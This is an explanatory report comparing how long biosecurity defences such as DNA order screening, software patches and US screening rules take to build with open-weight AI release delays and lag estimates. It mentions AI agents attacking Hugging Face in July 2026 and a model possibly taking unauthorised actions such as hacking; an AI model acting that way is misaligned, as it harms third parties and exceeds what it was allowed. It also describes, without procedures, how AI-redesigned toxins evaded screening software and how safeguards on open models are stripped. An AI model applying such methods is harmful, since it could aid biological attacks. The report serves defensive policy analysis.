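# How long biosecurity defences take to build, compared with delays of months in releasing open-weight AI models

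## Release delays, and what it means for a defence to be ready in time

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the billions of numbers that store what the model learned in training. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the most capable open-weight models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta release both open-weight and closed models.

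A release delay is the time during which a developer deliberately holds back the weights of a finished model. The usual argument for a delay is that a new model may help people do serious harm, and that society can protect itself but needs time to do so. In biology, protection means checking orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new pathogens, and preparing vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. Each defence has a lead time, which is the time from the decision to build it until it works at a stated level of coverage. Whether a delay of some months is worthwhile depends on how it compares with these lead times.

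### Why a release is final, and why biology comes up

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, because people can copy the model and run it on private machines. Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology research at the American research organisation RAND, tested several open-weight models with her team and found that removing their built-in safeguards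 took little skill or money.

Holding weights back has drawbacks. Open-weight models let hospitals, governments and researchers work without sending data to an outside company, and the provider cannot change or switch off a model they depend on. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that open models also strengthen defence, because more people can find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he thought the opposite was at least as likely.

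Biology is the usual reason for holding back open-weight models because a pathogen that passes from person to person keeps doing damage after the attacker has stopped, so a single successful attack could be a catastrophe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that nearly all the safety policies published by leading AI companies set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper adds that government bodies in Britain and the United States recognise restricting open-weight release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

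Researchers disagree about how much AI models add to the danger. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, one group with AI models and the other with the internet alone. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. Those percentages represent about four people against five, too few to establish a difference in either direction, and the models dated from mid-2025. A later analysis used the transcripts to examine how the novices had used the models. Such records matter because a trial's results soon become outdated. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter, describes a proposal to match participants' failures and successes to benchmark tasks, which would give researchers an estimate they could easily re-run on each new model. Results from written tests are more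 worrying. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that evaluates AI models, tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they beat every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge. However, Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on the long pathway to a weapon, and says that testing the whole pathway is really hard.

### The adaptation buffer

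In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner makes the clearest argument for treating delay as preparation time. She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepts their account of the threat but doubts that restriction can work for more than a couple of years.

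Her reason is that training the best model in the world costs more each year, while matching any level of performance that somebody has already reached costs less. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a handful of very large computing clusters, but a policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen, has to cover more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

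If that is right, restriction can postpone the spread of a dangerous capability but cannot prevent it, which leaves the question of how to use the time. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer, the period between seeing that a dangerous capability is coming and its becoming widely available. Developers can lengthen it by delaying wide availability, and she considers the current practice of keeping new frontier models private a useful kind of friction. Evaluators can also lengthen it by recognising a dangerous capability earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work.

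Toner thought that the buffer for one biological capability had already begun. She cited OpenAI's assessment of its Deep Research system, in which the company described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In her view, work on defences should have started then, without waiting for a particular open-weight model to appear.

Her list of biological defences (screening of DNA orders, broad-spectrum drugs and vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, disease surveillance) is a sketch, and she says she is not a biosecurity expert. She also acknowledges that the buffer may turn out too short, or the adaptations too hard. She gives no lead times, which her argument needs because a two-year buffer that is generous for a software update may be too short for a new class of drugs.

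A partial reply to this approach is that defenders will have better models than attackers and can use them to design vaccines or detect attacks. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. But better models do not remove the physical steps, which account for most of the waiting in biology.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Part of the buffer is the open-weight lag, which is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one when nobody deliberately delays release. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that this lag averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026.

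The figure is based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked back for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The number of days in between is that day's gap. This test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower, as long as the difference is within statistical error. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average gap grew to six months. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch found a gap of three months.

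Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading closed laboratories also keep some of their most capable models unreleased, so the index doesn't include them. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared private and public benchmarks and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch's average to seven or eight months. The post also warns that benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

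UK AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months, on cyber tasks only. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of June 2026 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from February on 70 short tasks, and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks. The institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed, but it may widen again. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI has recorded, and its result for GLM-5.2 does not show that open models will repeat them soon. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

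These figures are lower than many in Washington assumed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China, which produces most leading open-weight models, was six to twelve months behind.

For biology, no evaluator appears to have published a lag in months. UK AISI says outright that its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities. What exists for biology is a set of comparisons at single moments, and most of them suggest that open models are close behind:

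- Guerra describes the open-weight models that her team tested as quite comparable in capability to frontier models.
- Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, another RAND study, tested seven AI agents on choosing and operating specialised biological software. The agents managed the first steps, which could lower the expertise that such software demands. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026), in what appears to be an account of this study, lists DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1 among the models and singles out GLM-5.1 as the most successful.
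- OpenAI compared its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with its own frontier closed model in August 2025. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points lower, as Zhang reports.

When a test is nearly exhausted, a model from this month and one from last year can both score close to the maximum, so we can learn little from their scores about which is more capable or how far apart in time they are. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, and that recent progress shows up mainly in the difficult tasks most relevant to real-world risk. To estimate reliably how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, researchers would have to use those difficult tasks and compare models with known release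 dates, as UK AISI did for cyber.

Developers' own reports are unlikely to provide the missing measurement of the lag in biology. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 and found only one that met all four of their evaluation standards. The estimate of four to seven months comes from general and cyber tests, so the true lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

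### Delays that have happened

Deliberate delays have ranged from weeks to months. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the weights of the largest version for fear of misuse, publishing them about nine months later, in November. Its next well-known delay, of the open-weight model gpt-oss, was much shorter. OpenAI planned to publish the model in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the date to later in the summer, then postponed the release again in July for more safety tests. Epoch dates the release to 5 August, about three weeks after the July date and five to nine weeks after the June one.

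This delay probably did not give society any extra time. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, DeepSeek's R1 model of 28 May 2025 scores 142.2, and a model Alibaba published on 25 July scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, but at least two open-weight models of similar or greater general ability were available before OpenAI's. On the biology test above, Zhang reports comparable results for the May version of R1 and for Kimi K2, which were both already public. OpenAI's researchers nonetheless concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, so the delay may have withheld something.

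In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would hold back a closed model for six weeks and limit its use by employees (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said that without matching safeguards, people were more likely to misuse the model and it was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. He left open a longer delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic's engineers are to use the six weeks to improve the company's own protections. That may be enough time to improve a filter that detects misuse, but it is little guide to how long a vaccine programme needs.

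A developer may plan only a short delay between releasing a model and releasing its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for release by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) (CAISI is the American government's centre for testing AI). Outside evaluators had eleven days with the model before the weights were due.

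A developer can also use a delay to give selected defenders access to a model before its public release. This defender-first window helps only those defences that a better model can speed up.

### The stages of lead time

Building a defence involves five stages, and a model's release date affects them very unevenly.

1. **Decision and funding.** Somebody with authority accepts that the threat is real, picks a defence and finds the money. Evidence from a new model can shorten this stage.
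2. **Design.** Scientists or engineers work out the product, the software or the rule, and test it.
3. **Authorisation.** A regulator approves a drug or certifies a mask, or a legislature passes a law and an agency writes the detailed requirements.
4. **Production.** Factories make the goods, sometimes after somebody has built the factory.
5. **Deployment to a stated coverage.** The defence reaches the people, laboratories or companies that need it, and they use it.

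RAND (2026) proposes nine safeguards against AI-assisted biological attack and warns that some will take years to build, test and implement. How that time is divided between stages depends on the safeguard. Software needs almost no production but may take a long time to reach every user. Authorisation can take up most of a law's lead time, while a new drug is slow at nearly every stage.

Some stages can run at the same time, so the shortest possible lead time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Suppose a health ministry wants reusable masks for all its hospital staff. Finding the money takes four months. The manufacturer then needs eight months to set up a production line and make the masks, while a laboratory takes five months to certify the design. Fitting the masks and handing them out takes another three months. The lead time is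 4 + 8 + 3 = 15 months. Paying for a second production line might shorten it, but certifying the design in two months instead of five would not, because the manufacturer would still need eight months.

Coverage matters as much as the date. The first hospital in this example could have its masks months before the last, and a minister could truthfully announce in month thirteen that distribution had begun. A claim that a defence is "ready" means little unless it includes the share of staff, DNA orders or the population that the defence covers.

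Lead time is also different from response time, which is the time from the detection of an outbreak until a countermeasure reaches people. The ministry's masks had a lead time of fifteen months, but once they are in a warehouse, lorries might deliver them within two days of an alarm. Lead time and response time are easy to confuse in biology because advocates often describe a defence by its response time, such as the number of days a factory would need to make a vaccine after an outbreak. That number assumes that the factory, trained staff and regulatory arrangements already exist. A release delay can give people time to put those in place, but it adds no time for the response itself, which begins only after an outbreak is detected.

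### Counting the months that defenders have

Discussion of release delays tends to set the delay alone against the lead time, as if a three-month delay gave defenders three months. They have more than that. The capability shows itself in a closed model first, and the lag runs from then whether or not anyone later holds back weights. Good forecasting can add time before the closed model appears, and slow decisions take time away. The time available is therefore

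W + L + D − S,

where W is the warning before the capability appears in a closed model, L is the open-weight lag, D is the release delay and S is the time that passes before anyone starts work. A defence is ready in time if its remaining lead time is no longer than this sum.

If the health ministry has no advance warning but starts immediately, a lag of four to seven months plus a three-month delay gives it seven to ten months before the weights are public. By then it has its money, and the factory is three to six months into an eight-month job. Without the delay, the factory would be at most three months in. On these numbers, the three months move the work forward, but nobody gets a mask before the weights are public. The ministry would need a delay of eight to eleven months to finish in time. For a defence with a lead time of eight months, the lag alone would be too short, but the extra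 three months could be enough. Since neither the lag nor the lead time is known exactly, the benefit of a delay is a higher probability of finishing in time, which is covered in the comparison of three, six and twelve months.

D is the delay until the first open-weight model with the capability appears, whoever publishes it. One company's restraint adds nothing to D if a competitor releases an equivalent model the following week, as nearly happened in the summer of 2025. S can be large. If the ministry waits for the weights to become public before it asks for money, it will have used up both the lag and the delay, and the defence will still be fifteen months away.

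## Updating the software that checks DNA orders

Software that checks DNA orders should be one of the fastest biosecurity defences to update, because the work needs no factory or clinical trial. Between 2023 and 2025, a team led by Microsoft found a serious flaw in this software, helped to fix it and told the industry. Several people involved have since described when each step happened, so we can roughly separate how long the fix took to write from how long companies took to start using it.

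### How a company checks an order

A scientist who needs a particular gene usually orders it from a synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. Before making it, the company should know what the DNA does and who wants it.

Screening software compares each order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026), the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, since different stretches of DNA can carry instructions for the same protein. Under the usual rule, described in *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026), the software flags an order if its closest match in a comprehensive database is a sequence of concern, and otherwise the order can go ahead.

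When the software flags an order, a specialist at the company works out what the sequence does, because many flagged sequences turn out to be harmless. The company also checks that the customer is who they claim to be, that their institution is legitimate, and that the stated research makes sense. The company may still fill a flagged order, because vaccine developers and makers of diagnostic tests often need DNA from dangerous pathogens.

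Somebody also has to maintain the database. Governments keep lists of controlled pathogens and toxins, but Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* notes that these lists are not organised by sequence. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, therefore works on a shared database of sequences. In 2025 it set up a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, to agree with outside experts on which sequences every screening tool should catch.

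A handful of organisations supply the software. RTX BBN Technologies, the research arm of the defence company RTX, makes FAST-NA, and the research organisation Battelle makes UltraSEQ. The New York company Aclid sells a screening tool. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, maintains a free, open-source tool called the Common Mechanism, and the SecureDNA foundation offers another free service. Some large synthesis companies, such as Twist Bioscience, have built their own systems.

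These tools do well on ordinary sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a blinded comparison that the American standards institute NIST ran with the tools' developers. Every tool detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. Where tools disagreed, it was mostly because their developers defined sequences of concern differently or used different search methods. NIST built the dataset to test baseline performance, so the results are weak evidence of how well the tools detect deliberately redesigned proteins.

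### The flaw and the fix

AI models for protein design can propose proteins that do not exist in nature. These specialised tools are separate from chatbots, and many are free to download. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, whether the software that checks DNA orders would still recognise a toxin after a protein-design model had redesigned it.

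The work began with a single well-known toxin. Two leading synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the redesigned versions of it through their screening software, and nearly all the versions passed. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that there were four companies. At the workshop, a White House biosecurity official told Horvitz that he probably did not want to distribute the paper.

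The team then borrowed a procedure from computer security. Researchers who find a zero-day, a flaw that the defenders do not know about, normally tell the software's makers privately and publish only after a fix is available. The dates below come mostly from a Microsoft Research podcast with four members of the team.

| Date | Step | Time since the finding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the flaw | – |
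| October or early November 2023 | Developers fix their tools for the first toxin | 1–2 weeks |
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | The team tests four tools on 72 proteins, and developers revise them | up to 9–10 months |
| About July 2024 | The team tells IGSC members about the flaw and where to get updated software | about 9 months |
| December 2024 | A preprint appears without the sensitive details | about 14 months |
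| 2 October 2025 | The journal *Science* publishes the study | about 24 months |

Some of these dates are approximate. Horvitz said he thought the disclosure to IGSC members was in July. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* and *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* both say the confidential work took ten months, which would put its end in August. The figure of one to two weeks for the first fix is Wittmann's recollection two years later. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* gives it some support, as it lists an internal Microsoft report on the flaw, dated 27 October 2023, that already had "mitigations" in its title.

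The first fix was quick because it had to cover only one toxin. After developers changed their tools, they could detect redesigned versions of that toxin, but a tool adjusted to one example may miss others. The team therefore chose 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins, and produced 76,080 redesigned versions for the developers to test their tools on. The group met regularly for months while the developers revised their software. The effort was small by the standards of biodefence, with twelve named contributors from eight organisations.

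### Detection before and after

Published detection rates can look contradictory. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool originally flagged about 23% of the redesigned toxins, and that average detection reached 72% after most vendors upgraded. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) says that about 3% of potentially dangerous sequences still got through, which would mean the tools caught about 97%.

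The two figures most likely differ because they count different sequences. Many redesigned proteins would probably not work, and a company loses little security by letting a broken toxin through. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) used computer predictions to estimate which versions were most likely to keep their function, and claims a great improvement for those versions in particular. The 72% appears to cover all the redesigned proteins, while the 97% covers those most likely to work. Subtracting 23% from 72% doesn't give the overall improvement, because the 23% describes a single tool and the 72% is an average.

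The 97% figure depends on the predictions being right. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* notes that the team worked only on computers and made no proteins, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned toxins would have been toxic.

In a later laboratory study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made redesigned versions of harmless proteins and measured whether they still worked. They concluded that the design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and escaped detection. Checking the designs also took a lot of time, skill and money, which would be an obstacle for an attacker too. The result is reassuring about the updated software, but it is less informative about how much danger the flaw posed in 2023, when the software was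 weaker.

### Who installed the patch

A patch only helps once synthesis companies are running it. According to Wittmann, developers had added the first fix to all the major screening platforms within two weeks, but it is unclear from this how many of the platforms' customers were using the new version. When the team presented the full patch to the IGSC in 2024, members learned where to find the updated software. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium and is a vice president at Twist, said members were grateful to have off-the-shelf solutions.

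Microsoft goes further, saying that the patches "have now been adopted globally" and that the team delayed public disclosure until the protections were in widespread use. It doesn't say how many companies installed the update, what share of orders they handle, or by what date a given share of companies had installed it. Microsoft led the project, and there appears to be no independent count of adoption.

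How fast a patch spreads probably depends on how a company gets its software. If the supplier runs the tool on its own servers, one change can reach every customer at once. A company that runs its own copy has to install the update, check that it works with its ordering system and handle any extra orders it flags. Companies outside the IGSC may not have heard the announcement. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024) say in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the consortium represents a majority of the global synthesis market, so even if every member adopted the patch, part of the market would be left out.

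The best way to find out how far the 2024 patch has spread would be to send companies realistic test orders that include redesigned proteins. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose a goal for 2030 that 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic test orders. We know roughly when the patch became available, but without test results we don't know when it reached any given level of coverage.

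### False alarms and the cost of review

The work of reviewing flagged orders limits how sensitive screening software can be in practice. Developers could catch every redesigned toxin by making their software flag almost everything, but DNA synthesis companies would then have to review all those flags.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders a month and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then have about 100 false alarms to review each month. If an update raises the rate to 3%, they have about 300. At half an hour each, the 200 extra reviews take about 100 hours a month, even if no attacker ever places an order.

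*Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening* (2024) argues that false alarms, and the expert review they require, make screening unreliable and expensive. It proposes the search method that SecureDNA uses, which avoids flagging anything also found in known harmless sequences. Asimov Press also argues that a database of every gene of every regulated pathogen would flag many sequences that pose no threat, while still missing toxins from unstudied organisms.

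Customer checks also cost money. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order and names cost as a major barrier to wider screening. That is not much for one order, but it adds up for a company with many small orders, and its competitors may not be paying it at all. The study examines whether AI can help with the checks. If it can, companies could afford to follow up more flags and might accept more sensitive software.

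False alarms also give a developer a reason to hold back an update. eWeek reported that "most" vendors had upgraded, which implies that at least one had not by the time of the *Science* paper. The team's 2026 follow-up study describes all four tools as recently patched, so either every vendor had updated by then or the two sources differ on what counts as a patch.

### Tests and upgrades in 2026

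In July 2026 much of the same team published a harder test of the four tools, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). The score penalised both missed hazards and false alarms. Two tools performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many hazards and one flagged too many harmless sequences, but newer versions of both did better. Some of that newer software existed before the test, and developers wrote some in response to it.

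The authors conclude that even a determined attacker using today's common design tools would probably have an order flagged. They tested only the software, not how companies use it, so this holds only where a company runs an up-to-date version of one of the screening tools and follows up on its flags. Some of the authors develop or use these screening tools, although NIST's blinded comparison found similarly good performance on ordinary sequences.

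They are less confident about the future. Every current tool checks for resemblance to something already known. If design models learn to make working proteins that resemble nothing in the databases, similar patches will not be enough. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, likens this to an earlier change in genetic engineering that forced every company to start comparing proteins as well as DNA. Screening adapted to that change and to the first protein design models, but she thinks the present approach has limited time left.

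The proposed successor would screen by predicted function, estimating what an ordered sequence does whether or not it looks like a known hazard. This could also reduce false alarms, since today's tools sometimes flag a harmless gene only because it comes from a regulated organism. But biologists often cannot predict what an unfamiliar protein does. For some orders, the sequence alone may contain too little information, and the software would also have to consider the rest of the order and the customer.

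Wittmann and colleagues report that early work on systems that screen DNA orders by predicted function has begun, but that none is ready for operational use. Since then, at least one company, the startup Radical Numerics, has said its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a *Wired* article in November 2026. This is the company's own description, and recognising a pathogen is a different task from clearing thousands of commercial DNA orders without too many false alarms. Screening by predicted function is still a research project, and nobody has a basis for estimating how many months it will take to develop.

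### How long an update takes

The evidence suggests that updating existing software takes, before installation, one or two weeks for an emergency fix covering one toxin and about ten months for a patch that developers have tested on dozens of proteins and can offer to the whole industry. If Microsoft is right that the patch was widely adopted by the time *Science* published the study, installation took at most another fifteen months or so, making the total about two years at most.

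The tested patch would just about be ready within the seven to ten months that defenders would get from the open-weight lag and a three-month release delay. In 2023 they had neither, because the design tools were already free to download. The team instead gained time by keeping the finding secret, which it could do only as long as nobody else published the same flaw.

The next round may be quicker. Wittmann says the team spent between a year and a half and two years working out what it could safely publish. IBBIS now runs a system through which approved researchers can request the sensitive data, and other teams can copy that system. This mostly shortens the time to publication, but the patch itself should also take less time because the method has been tested and the developers have worked together before. Diggans would like the exercise repeated every six months, because the design tools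 in the *Science* study were already two years old when it was published.

Nearly everything the team needed was in place before it found the flaw. Synthesis companies had screening software and staff to review its flags, and the developers knew their code well enough to change it within days. Through the IGSC, the team could reach dozens of competing companies without telling the public. Keeping all this ready costs money between emergencies. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that somebody must fund regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers use them. Few people are available to do this work, and IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy from June 2026, counts fewer than 50 worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. Software updates also do not help with companies that do not screen their orders.

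## Making DNA order screening compulsory

Many large synthesis companies screen their orders voluntarily, but a company that skips the checks saves money and can charge less. A government can require every company to screen, or it can stop its own money from going to companies that don't. The United States has used the second approach since 2024, and Congress is considering a general requirement. Most steps have a public date, so we can compare how long the government took to decide on a rule with how long it allowed for implementing it.

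### Voluntary guidance

In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that people could misuse the technology. Private organisations responded before the government did, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). By the mid-2000s these organisations had developed screening software that synthesis companies could choose to use.

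The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance for these companies on 27 November 2009, allowed 60 days for comments and received 22 responses. HHS published the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), on 13 October 2010, ten and a half months after the draft. The guidance recommended screening but did not require it.

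HHS replaced this document thirteen years later, on 13 October 2023. The new version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), still recommended checking for regulated organisms and toxins. It added that screening should expand to cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity as knowledge and methods improved. Following the guidance was still voluntary.

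### The 2024 framework

At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also covered synthetic DNA. Six months later, on 29 April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The White House had little power to compel private DNA companies without a new law, but it could attach conditions to research grants. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework's rules.

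Suppliers had to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for three years. They also had to state publicly that they were doing this, according to guidance from Rutgers University in the US. At first they had to check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the individual letters of DNA or RNA. That threshold was to fall to 50 on 13 October 2026. Suppliers could choose their own screening software, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes, and were to apply NIST's standards where these existed.

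According to Northwestern University's *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*, a revision in September 2024 delayed the start date by adding a grace period until April 2025. The duties for suppliers took effect on 26 April 2025, almost exactly a year after the framework was published.

### Eighteen months to replace it

Nine days later, on 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. It directed agencies to revise or replace the framework by early August 2025, a deadline the White House missed by 15 months.

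During that time it was hard to tell which rules applied. ASPR said on its web page that agencies would revise or replace the framework, and promised an update. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration "nixed" it. Yet in early October 2026 the lawyer Ashwin Ram was still treating a new standard as due to start on 13 October, the date set in 2024. From that day, companies would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even those that did not resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this, but Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) reports that it had not issued any as of 2 October.

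The White House finally published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026.

ChinaTalk attributes the long wait to the administration largely losing interest in biosecurity after the 2025 order. In its view, concern about AI risks, including biological ones, grew again after events such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. This may partly explain the delay, but the new policy is also more demanding than the old one, and officials presumably spent some of the 18 months drafting it and agreeing on which agency would do what.

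### What the 2026 policy requires

The main change is that suppliers can no longer attest to their own screening. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from a certified "Adherent Supplier". HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep the public list of these suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* by the research compliance training provider CITI Program. To get on the list, a supplier must send its orders to a screener (whoever runs the software that checks the sequence) that NIST has tested and verified.

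| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence covered | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Choice of software | The supplier decides | NIST must have verified the screener |
| Evidence of compliance | The supplier's own public statement | A place on the government's list |
| Reporting | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders to the authorities, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
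| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Customer checks, with sequence screening from October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside company sees an order before the DNA is made. The 2024 framework put duties on the manufacturers of these machines, including sequence screening from October 2026, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. The 2026 policy builds the check into new machines, which must get authorisation for each job from a verified screener. NIST must verify the conditions for any limited offline use.

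NIST will do more than approve software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that NIST will write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by posing as an attacker. These tests could supply the independent evidence that was missing for the 2024 software patch.

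The penalties apply to the buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

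### The critical path runs through NIST

The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. If the 340 days are counted from 5 November 2026, they end on 11 October 2027, which agrees with NTI's statement that the policy will be in full force that month.

Several steps have to happen in order before then:

1. NIST writes the standards that screeners must meet.
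2. NIST tests screeners and verifies those that pass.
3. Suppliers connect their ordering systems to a verified screener and apply for a place on the list.
4. HHS publishes the list with enough suppliers on it for laboratories to go on working.
5. Universities and other institutions stop buying from anyone else.

To illustrate with invented durations, suppose NIST takes five months to write the standards and two months to test the first screeners. Suppliers and HHS then need two months, and universities need another two to change their purchasing systems, for a total of 11 months, just inside the 340 days. If the standards take eight months instead of five, every later step moves back by three months, and the policy takes full effect in January 2028. Suppliers can improve their customer checks and record-keeping while they wait, but finishing early does not bring the end date forward, because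 they cannot qualify without a verified screener.

NIST has already compared screening tools in a blinded test, and every tool did well. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends basing enforceable requirements on NIST's benchmarks, which she describes as maturing. At least some existing tools should therefore be able to pass a test of ordinary sequences soon after NIST sets the pass mark. Standards for redesigned proteins and for the offline use of benchtop machines will probably take longer.

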